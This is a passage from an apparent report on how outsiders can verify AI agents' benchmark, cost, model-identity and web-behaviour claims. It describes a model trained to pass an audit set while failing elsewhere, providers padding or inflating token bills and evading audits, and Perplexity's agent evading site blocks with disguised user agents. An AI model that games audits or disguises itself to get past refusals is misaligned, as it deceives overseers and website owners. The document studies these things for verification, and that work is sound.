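Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used HAL's records to work out what a rerun costs. Testing one agent across the suite typically costs about $800 in fees to model providers. The median run of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, cost $140, but the most expensive cost $2,829 before any savings from reusing earlier computation. In most cases, HAL runs each agent on each task only once. Five tries, the number used on the separate benchmark Terminal-Bench, would bring the typical bill to about $4,000. A company can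 easily afford that, but it is a lot for a customer or an unfunded researcher who wants to check a single number.

Ndzomga also proposes a cheaper method: running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserves the ranking, because very easy and very hard tasks do little to distinguish agents. In the hardest trial, which involved scaffolds absent from the earlier data, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. An outsider could therefore use the method to test a claim that Quillon outperforms a rival, but not a claim that it completes 78% of the tasks.

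Commercial testers and benchmark owners also run their own evaluations. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Artificial Analysis, which had access before the launch, found that this happened on about 8% of its tasks and counted Opus 4.8's answers in the score. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 filling in and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, a drop from second place to 94th.

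Both of Vals AI's figures are valid. The higher one is closer to what a customer receives with the fallback switched on, while the lower one measures how often Fable 5 itself answers correctly. The underlying model may be more capable than either figure suggests, but outsiders could not test Mythos 5 to find out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation was unwilling to expose its secret questions.

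A rerun can also go out of date as quickly as an audit, because Anthropic can retune the safeguards at any time. *Silent Updates* (2026) found across nine AI providers that outsiders generally cannot confirm that a company serves the same model it evaluated.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A rerun requires either public test questions or a developer and tester who trust each other with their secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose to avoid both with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The method also relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file. Changing the file in any way changes its hash. A test would proceed as follows:

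1. The sealed environment starts up from public software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running and which key belongs to it.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions and grading code. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The environment decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
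4. The chip signs a record that ties together the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The environment publishes the record in a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model in such an environment, the software checks that its hash matches the one in the log and attaches signed evidence to each answer.

The last step would close the gap between the tested model and the one in use. The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's servers with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It worked, but at about 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). In the paper's price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 is for the slower processor without the sealed environment.

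Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of secure GPUs at under 7% for a model of similar size and close to zero for a larger one. Schnabl and colleagues noted that secure GPUs could not yet work together, which limited the size of the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems in which they can, with the connections between GPUs also encrypted.

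Everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Running the test on several makers' chips would guard against a false result from one of them, but a flaw in any chip could then leak the model or the questions. The prototype's benchmarks were also separate prompts. To test an agent like Quillon this way, the auditor would have to put the scaffold and copies of the websites inside the sealed environment as well, or the record would cover only part of the test.

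A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and it does not require trust in the hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these proofs for benchmark scores. The developer commits to a fixed set of secret weights and publishes a proof that they produced the stated score on a public test. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

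Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving about 86 tokens per minute for Google's open model Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 with the work spread over many machines. Checking a proof takes less than four seconds. At the slower rate, proving 100,000 tokens of an agent's output would take more than 19 hours.

In August 2026 a startup called Attestable announced that it had solved the problem of verifying AI output efficiently, and reported 53 tokens per second for a larger Gemma model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a consultancy's review, notes that the company labelled these results "alpha", did not name its proof system and had published nothing that would let a third party rerun the benchmark. Outsiders therefore could not verify the company's claim at that point.

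### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes that a particular model achieved a particular score on a particular test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that this score can be a poor guide to how the model performs on other questions. Acting as a dishonest developer, they engineered a model's training data so that it would behave well on the audit questions and badly elsewhere. The model could earn a genuine certificate of over 99% accuracy on the audit set, yet it scored below 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, but it was wrong to assume that a fixed set of questions represents all the others.

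Even an honest score may not support the conclusion a developer draws from it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the developer claims, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence connects the two. Conclusive proof of Quillon's 78% score on WebErrands would not show that the agent can handle a customer's tax return.

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that technical verification can undermine accountability. They say researchers make a governance problem computable by replacing it with a simplified version that depends on shared but unexamined assumptions. Dishonest companies can exploit the differences between the real problem and the simplified version, and the public trusts these companies more because a formal process appears to vouch for them. A customer may therefore question a certified score less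 than an unsupported one.

*Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) supports cryptographic checks. It argues that conventional audits are expensive or heavily manual, and that legal demands for transparency conflict with protecting confidential data and proprietary models. A cryptographic proof would ease that conflict by showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. This is a good reason to develop such proofs, but it does not answer the objection that people will read too much into them.

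Luck and colleagues come closer to an answer by defining a stricter standard, under which a certificate must also hold for new examples of the same kind as those in the audit. They prove that a general design meets this standard, which closes the loophole they had exploited. The standard cannot ensure that the examples resemble what customers will ask an agent to do, and whether they do is a matter of judgement. Paris and colleagues call for verification methods that combine technical and non-technical checks.

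Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a non-technical check for research papers. Authors would publish the material needed to rerun a safety test wherever that is safe, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel. If neither is possible, they could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The proposal applies to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that has no power over what a company puts in its system card.

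## Costs: prices, billed tokens and cost per task

A claim about what an agent costs may refer to its list price, the amount on the bill, the cost of completing a task, or the money a buyer will save. The table has a separate grade for each, because a page that is accurate about one can be vague or wrong about another. "Provider" means the company that runs the model and charges for its use, which may be the agent's developer, another AI company or a reseller.

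| Claim | Example | What would settle it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | Further use costs $4 per million tokens. | The price page and a bill | 1 |
| Amount billed, arithmetic | 12,000 tokens at $15 per million come to $0.18. | The reported token count and the price list | 1 |
| Amount billed, hidden tokens | The model used 10,000 tokens for reasoning. | The provider's records of what the model generated | 3 |
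| Cost per task | A typical task costs about $0.30. | The developer's usage records; for a named set of public tasks, a tester's own bills | 3 as worded, 1 for named public tasks |
| Savings | Customers cut their costs by 40%. | Customers' records and a comparison group | 3 for other customers' savings, 1 for a buyer's own trial |

List prices are easy to check but are a poor guide to the cost of a job. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, gives the price of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. At that rate, 12,000 output tokens cost about a third of a cent, compared with 18 cents at $15 per million. But one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job, or may fail at it.

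### Tokens that customers pay for but cannot see

Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning as output even when they don't show it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites documentation in which OpenAI and Google state this. In the paper's example, a model used 2,624 reasoning tokens to produce a 326-token answer.

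According to *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), providers hide the reasoning for security and privacy, and to stop competitors from training similar models on it. Some providers show a summary instead, but customers cannot use it to count the tokens.

Suppose a provider charges $15 per million output tokens and bills a customer for 12,000 of them, or $0.18. The customer sees a 2,000-token answer, which accounts for $0.03. The customer must rely on the provider's count for the other $0.15, five-sixths of the bill.

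An agent makes the problem larger because it calls the model many times in one task. The token count also matters under a subscription. If Quillon's developer overstated usage by 10%, the 5 million included tokens in claim 1 would run out after the customer had actually used about 4.5 million.

### What a customer can check alone

Anyone can recompute a bill from the reported usage. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, did so for ten gateways, which are resellers that offer several companies' models through one account. They sent the same set of prompts to each and applied the gateway's published rates, with a separate rate for cached input (text the provider has recently processed and can reuse cheaply):

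expected cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cache price + output × output price

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the expected amount. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more.

A matching bill shows only that the gateway correctly multiplied its reported token counts by its prices. One of the eight gateways with matching bills reported 365,097 output tokens, while OpenAI's own service reported 201,060 for almost the same amount of input. The gateway may have inflated the count, lengthened the answers or used a different model, and the bill would have matched in each case. For seven of the ten gateways, the calculation included no cached tokens, because the gateway either had no cache price or did not apply the discount, whereas OpenAI's service counted nearly half the input as cached.

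A provider can also raise the bill by making the model write more, even if it counts every token correctly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this, including a hidden instruction to give fuller explanations, on four open models. Each made the average answer at least ten times longer, while accuracy fell by an average of only about two percentage points.

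They then designed a test that needs no help from the provider. The tester asks 20 questions twice, once as written and once with a request for a longer answer. An ordinary model writes much more the second time, but a model that the provider has already pushed to be wordy writes about the same amount because its first answer was already long. A question scores one point if the answer grows by no more than 60% and two if it doesn't grow at all. The test raises an alarm if the three highest scores add up to at least three.

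In trials where the provider padded anywhere from none to all of its answers, this test raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average. With 50 questions, the figure rose to 94.4%. False alarms averaged under 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model whose only instruction was the standard one to be a helpful assistant.

Chen and colleagues tested 15 commercial services that offered OpenAI's models, and seven set off the alarm. They stress that this does not prove deliberate padding. In their table, six of the seven had the lowest score that triggers an alarm. All seven were among the ten services advertising GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Luna, while all four advertising the older GPT-4o mini passed. The newer models may respond less to requests for length. Running the test on OpenAI's own service would help distinguish that explanation from padding by resellers.

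### Audits that need more access

Even when customers can read every word they pay for, they may not know how many tokens the model used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus") or as four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). The customer sees the same word either way, so a provider could report four tokens when the model used two.

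One remedy is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that customers can object to implausible splits. The researchers proved that finding the longest plausible split is computationally intractable in general, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding it. Using a simple shortcut, a provider could overcharge users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2% under the loosest standard of plausibility the researchers tested, and by 0.28% under the strictest.

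One proposal is to charge by the character, which would remove any gain from splitting the same text into more tokens. For example, if tokens average four characters, $15 per million tokens becomes $3.75 per million characters. The provider's average profit could stay the same, though its margin would vary from one answer to the next. This would work well for visible text, but customers cannot count hidden characters or hidden tokens.

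A second remedy is a statistical audit. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes one in which the auditor sends prompts to the provider and uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how many tokens each answer should have taken. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by 1 plus a small weight times the number of tokens reported above the estimate. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which has less than a 5% chance of ever happening to an honest provider. If the weight is 0.01 and the provider reports five excess tokens per answer, the score grows by 5% each time and passes 20 at the 62nd answer. In the paper's experiments, about 70 answers were enough to detect several kinds of misreporting. Anyone who can run an open model can obtain its token probabilities,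 but the provider has to supply them for a proprietary model.

Neither remedy covers reasoning that the customer never sees. CoIn, a method from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, is designed for that case:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks. Using software chosen by the auditor, it converts each token and each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
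2. The provider calculates a hash of each list and combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. It gives this final hash to the auditor, which commits it to a particular set of tokens.
3. A customer who doubts the bill picks some blocks at random. The provider reveals the numbers for about a tenth of the tokens in each block, and the auditor checks them against the final hash.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This step is meant to catch filler.

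CoIn caught up to 94.7% of inflated bills when there were three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when fake tokens amounted to 10%. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider gains less from inflation on that scale, but the sums can still be large. If a company spends $1 million a year and five-sixths of that is for hidden tokens, inflating those tokens by 10% would cost it about $83,000. CoIn also wrongly flags some honest providers, which would then have to show the customer the original reasoning to clear themselves. The procedure depends on the provider's cooperation.

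PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, requires less from the provider during an audit. It predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, and flags bills that are far from the prediction. But the auditor trains the predictor on data that the provider supplies. Short and long reasoning can also lead to the same answer to the same question, so the auditor has to tolerate large differences between the bill and the prediction.

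Acting as a dishonest provider, Hoque and colleagues got inflated bills past CoIn, PALACE and the statistical audit. All three are vulnerable because the provider controls the evidence. For example, CoIn's final hash shows that the provider has committed to a certain text, but not that the model wrote that text while answering the question. These audits could still deter crude overcharging, but passing one does not prove that a bill is correct.

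Stronger evidence would have to come from the computation itself. A counter inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described in the previous section, could sign a receipt for the tokens it processed. Hoque and colleagues observe that this would verify the count for visible text, but a provider could still feed the counter made-up reasoning tokens. The receipt would therefore also have to cover token generation.

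*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs to audit a sample of requests, and reports only minor overhead. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) ties the model's computation, the token count and the charge to the same request, so that an auditor can match each accepted request to one receipt and recalculate the bill. The provider has to build either design into its service. Until it does, the hidden part of a bill stays at grade 3, and a customer's main protection is a spending limit.

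### What a task costs

Customers can avoid much of this uncertainty by adding up what they pay for each task. If the provider inflates its token count, the task costs more, and customers can compare that cost with a competitor's without knowing why it is higher.

Two public projects measure cost in this way. One is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where the original runs by Kapoor and Stroebl cost an average of $1.84 each. Outsiders can't infer a particular product's cost from that average because, as Ndzomga notes, cost depends on the benchmark, scaffold and model. Kapoor and Stroebl have paused adding new models to the leaderboard, so it is of little help with the latest ones.

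In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a cost per task for every model in its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. It divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. The cloud services company DoiT quotes Artificial Analysis's mid-2026 figures as $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Newer figures are not directly comparable, because the tests in the index have since changed.

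Cost per task depends heavily on how it is averaged. The current version of the index, 5.0.1, has 5,156 tasks. Of these, 4,000 are questions with a short written answer, and only 91 are office projects in which an agent may take up to 500 turns, so a simple average would mostly reflect the price of answering questions. By August, Artificial Analysis was describing its cost per task as a weighted average. If the weights are the same as in the index score, the 4,000 questions count for 25% of the average instead of 78%.

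The figures are also partly estimates. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company combines the token counts that providers report with separate measurements of how often each model typically reuses cached text. This should give a fair idea of a normal bill, but it doesn't independently verify the token counts.

Claim 2 on the Quillon page is that a typical task costs about $0.30, but the page does not define "typical" or specify whether the figure includes failed attempts. Customers can find out what their own tasks cost, but only the developer has the records of everyone else's. If the page named a public set of tasks and the settings used, an outsider could run them and compare the bills with the claimed figure.

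### From cost per attempt to cost per success

An agent that fails often can be expensive even if each attempt is cheap. DoiT divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of a solved task. At $0.18 per attempt and a 60% success rate, a customer pays $18 for 100 attempts and gets 60 solved tasks, or $0.30 per solved task.

If the customer retries every failure, the formula works only under these assumptions:

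- Each new attempt has the same 60% chance of success, whatever happened before.
- Failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.
- The customer can recognise a failure at no cost.
- A failure does no damage.

The first assumption is often unrealistic, because an agent may solve some tasks every time and others never. Suppose it always solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the customer tries each of the other 40 three times before giving up. The customer then pays for 180 attempts, or $32.40, which is $0.54 per solved task. Checking the results can add even more to the cost. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each result, every attempt costs another dollar. Under the original assumptions, this raises the cost per solved task from $0.30 to about $1.97, most of which is wages.

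DoiT argues that OpenAI's model is often cheaper per task but that Anthropic's costs less once reliability is taken into account. The formula allows this, but at mid-2026 prices it would take a very large difference in reliability. Opus 5 cost 1.95 times as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, so even if Opus 5 never failed, it would be cheaper per success only if Sol succeeded less than about 51% of the time. The argument is stronger when failures are expensive, and DoiT recommends adding the cost of cleaning up errors that automatic checks miss.

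### Savings and productivity

A savings claim compares actual costs with what they would have been without the agent, which nobody can observe directly. Costs from before the company adopted the agent are a poor substitute, because the company may have since changed its staff, had a quiet quarter, or given the agent only the easy cases. A comparison group addresses these problems, ideally one created by randomly assigning similar tasks to be done with or without the agent.

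The developer's usage logs are also not enough to establish whether an agent saves money. They can record that the agent closed 1,000 customer enquiries, but not how many of those customers phoned the next day or how long employees spent correcting mistakes. That information is in the buyer's records of working hours, complaints and refunds. A buyer can therefore test a promised saving in its own business, but an outsider can't check another company's reported saving without access to that company's records.

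In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised test of whether AI tools make programmers faster. They recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

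The tools dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than current agents, so the 19% figure is not a guide to what a buyer would find today. Customer testimonials are still weak evidence of savings, because experienced people misjudged whether the tools sped up or slowed down their own work. Such tests are also becoming harder to run. METR reported in February 2026 that a follow-up with newer tools was difficult to interpret, partly because many programmers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI.

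## Identity: which model is running and whether an agent identifies itself to websites

A provider can also cut its costs by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The customer then gets less than they paid for, even if the price list and the token count are both correct. In that case, claim 3 on the Quillon page, that every task runs on Corvus 4, would be false. Claim 5 is that Quillon identifies itself to websites and obeys robots.txt. This claim is much easier to test, because every visit leaves a record on the website owner's server.

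### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave open models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a hidden instruction to introduce themselves as Meta's Llama, and the models usually did. Without that instruction, they gave their model family and developer but could not reliably state their size.

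Statistical tests instead compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy of the advertised model. Models choose their words partly at random, so the tester needs many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works as follows:

1. The tester takes 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and asks the service to continue each one about ten times, which gives 250 answers.
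2. The tester collects the same number of answers from the reference copy, using the same settings.
3. For each prompt, a program compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same character or token. It averages these counts for pairs from the service, pairs from the reference, and mixed pairs.
4. The program adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third.
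5. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the score. If the real score is higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the service and the reference write differently.

Suppose two answers from the service match at 14 positions on average, two answers from the reference match at 12, and an answer from the service matches one from the reference at 9. The score is 14 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both were the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the score would be close to zero.

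The table shows how often this test detected different kinds of change. In a quantised copy, the provider has rounded the model's weights to save memory. A watermarked copy leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its text.

| What the service ran | How often the test detected it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| A different model, unless both were Llama models | 100% | Gao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B instead of the larger Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | Gao and colleagues |
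| A quantised or watermarked copy | 77% (median) | Gao and colleagues |
| A quantised copy for one answer in five | About 5%, the same as the rate of false alarms | Cai and colleagues |

The 77% figure may be too high. When Cai and colleagues tried the test on quantised copies of smaller models, it detected fewer than 20% of them, even though every answer came from a copy.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from nine companies. They flagged 11, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

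A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not why. The provider may have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the settings. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference model's, which a changed setting could explain. Honest providers also run the same model on different hardware and software, which can change its outputs. Cai and colleagues asked several services for each model's most likely answer to 100 questions, and the results never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

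A provider determined to cheat can also evade the test by using the cheaper model for a fraction of requests, as in the last row of the table, or by recognising well-known test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model.

### Closed models and their resellers

Gao and colleagues could run their own reference copy because Meta publishes Llama's weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-5, so the only reference is OpenAI's service. A tester can compare a reseller's answers with OpenAI's, or OpenAI's answers today with last month's. Neither comparison shows that OpenAI is running the model it names. Token probabilities would reveal much smaller differences than text does, but using them to confirm a model's identity requires both the reference weights and the provider's cooperation.

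Most recent work therefore concentrates on resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting where the access comes from. They often sell it in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. The paper identified 17 of these services and found that researchers had used them in 187 academic papers.

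They then examined 24 model offerings from three of the services. Their main tool sends each offering a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven offerings matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one only loosely. Two offerings sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small open model, GLM-4-9B. In trials where they knew which model was running, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.

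Cost-cutting doesn't explain all 11 mismatches. One reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5 mini looked like the full GPT-5. Either those resellers gave customers a more expensive model than they ordered, or the tool doesn't reliably distinguish closely related models. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence rather than proof, and do not infer that a reseller intended to deceive.

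A reseller can also provide the right model but much worse results. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the correct model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause. A customer who cares mainly about quality would learn more from testing the service's answers than from checking which model it runs.

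Newer methods are more accurate or need less data. *KBF* (2026) tests which facts a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that the paper counts as economically relevant and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest services. With so few honest services, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%.

Several groups have worked on partial substitution, the tactic that defeated the earlier test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) both estimate what share of requests goes to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) aims to distinguish substitution from honest providers' use of undocumented settings and default instructions, which also change the output. These settings and instructions tend to shift every answer a little, whereas occasional substitution produces a few answers that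 are very unusual for the advertised model. *API-TAIL* looks for these outliers and reports detecting low rates of substitution with few queries.

An agent is harder to test than a plain model service. Quillon's customers reach Corvus 4 only through the scaffold, which may also use a second model for small steps like summarising a page. A fair comparison would require a reference copy of Corvus 4 inside the same scaffold, which only the developer has. Claim 3 therefore stays at grade 3 (checkable with granted access). The claim that a reseller's plain interface runs a named model is closer to grade 2 (refutable from outside), if the tester can compare it with the official service.

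### How a website recognises an agent

A robots.txt file can apply to all automated visitors or only to those it names. Its rules are only requests, which a visitor can ignore or never read.

A website's owner can try to recognise a visitor by its user-agent string, a line of text that comes with each request and names the software making it. One of Perplexity's strings, for example, contains "Perplexity-User/1.0" and a link to an explanation. *What is PerplexityBot?*, a guide from the bot-tracking company Known Agents, warns that a matching entry in a server's log is not proof of the visitor's identity, because anyone can copy the string.

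Published address ranges are stronger evidence. Each request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, and a developer can list the addresses its agents use. Faking one is difficult because the website sends its reply to that address. This method works for agents that run on the developer's servers, but not for those that run on a customer's computer. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, a report from a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, says that Perplexity's browser Comet appears to fetch pages from the user's machine, so its requests carry the user's IP address. They also carry Chrome's user-agent string, because Comet is built on the same software as Chrome.

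A digital signature avoids the reliance on addresses. RFC 9421, an internet standard, describes how to sign web requests:

1. The developer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software lists the parts that the signature will cover, such as the website's domain name, the time and an expiry date.
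3. The software uses the private key to calculate a signature from those parts. It adds the signature to the request, along with the list of covered parts and a label for the key.
4. The website obtains the public key and checks the signature against the request it received. The check fails if someone has changed a covered part or signed with another key.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the developer's private key signed those parts of the request. The expiry date limits how long a copied request remains usable. A website owner can use the signature to confirm that a particular visit came from Quillon. The signature doesn't identify the customer who gave the instruction or show that the agent will behave well. It also doesn't show that Quillon always identifies itself, since the company could make other visits without signing them.

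Signing is also simpler for an agent on the developer's own servers. If the agent runs on a customer's computer, the developer must either store a key there, where the customer could copy it, or sign each request remotely.

At the end of 2025, few developers used any of these methods. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, while 6 used strings like Chrome's and residential or local IP addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, though other developers may have started since. Six developers stated that their crawlers respect robots.txt, and 16 published no clear statement about how their agents behave on the web. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems.

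For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is AI, though some may do so anyway.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, ran the kind of test that the Index lacks. Some customers had complained that Perplexity was still obtaining pages from which they had blocked it. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe what Cloudflare did:

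1. It bought new domain names that no search engine had indexed and that nobody had a way to discover.
2. It put a robots.txt file on each site asking all automated visitors to stay away, and set the firewall to block both of Perplexity's declared user agents.
3. It asked Perplexity's answer engine questions about the sites.
4. It compared the answers with the sites' content and examined the visits.

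Perplexity answered with details from the blocked pages. When the firewall stopped requests labeled as Perplexity's, others arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses changed as Cloudflare blocked them. When Cloudflare managed to block these requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer.

Cloudflare then ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt restriction but served a block page, the crawler stopped again, and no disguised crawler followed. The comparison shows that an AI company can answer users' questions and still respect a site's refusal.

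Any website owner could repeat the basic test without the developer's help, using a new domain, a server log and an ordinary Perplexity account. If nobody else knows the domain, a visit just after the owner asks Perplexity about it almost certainly results from the question. The owner could strengthen the evidence by putting an invented fact on the page. If the fact appears in the answer, Perplexity has obtained the page's content, whoever owns the IP address that fetched it.

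An even simpler version would test the first half of claim 5. The owner asks Quillon to open a page on a new site, then reads the user-agent string in the log. If even one visit looks like ordinary Chrome, carries no signature, and comes from an address that isn't on the developer's published list, the claim that the agent identifies itself is false. Properly identified visits wouldn't show how Quillon behaves when a site blocks it, however many there were, so the claim as a whole is grade 2.

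Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity sent 3–6 million disguised requests a day, along with 20–25 million declared ones, across tens of thousands of domains. A website owner could not reproduce this estimate because it relied on Cloudflare's view of traffic to many customers' sites and on machine learning to recognise the disguised visitor. Cloudflare also sells tools that block bots, and its post promotes them.

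Perplexity mainly disputed the estimate. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity said Cloudflare had confused it with unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic Cloudflare reported, though Perplexity is still responsible for requests BrowserBase makes on its behalf. Outsiders cannot check the figure without records from Perplexity or BrowserBase. Even if it is correct, it does not explain how the content of the secret sites got into Perplexity's answers.

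Corral and colleagues expected Perplexity's behaviour to change as soon as they published, so a clean result from a new test today would not show that they were wrong in 2025.

### Whether a user's agent is a crawler

Perplexity also argued that the rules for crawlers do not apply to it. A crawler collects pages in bulk, usually to build a search index or train a model. According to Search Engine Land's *AI search fight*, Perplexity says its assistant fetches a page only when a user asks for something, much as a browser or email program does.

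This is a reasonable argument about robots.txt. People who open a page in Chrome don't check the file first, and it is not obvious why they should have to when an assistant opens the page for them. Staufer and colleagues likewise note that robots.txt was designed for crawlers rather than for agents acting on their own. But website owners may lose revenue if people read an assistant's summary instead of visiting the page.

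The argument is much weaker as a defense of disguising an agent. Perplexity already had a user-agent string for visits on behalf of users, and the site had blocked it. Someone who sends an assistant to a shop may think the shop should let the assistant in, but that doesn't entitle the assistant to return under another name after being turned away.

The disagreement also affects how to read claim 5, because Quillon's developer could say that its promise to obey robots.txt covers only the crawler that builds its search index, not visits made for customers. A page that named each type of visit separately would give website owners a definite claim to test.

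### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have begun to consider who is responsible when an agent visits a site whose owner has told it to stay away. According to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026), Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity over Comet began in November 2025. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

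On 9 March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon, barring Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordering it to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" of a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Perplexity had continued to access Amazon's systems after receiving a formal demand to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order while it considered the case.

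On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Act because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The Act applies to a person who gains access, and the court regarded Comet's assistant as "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

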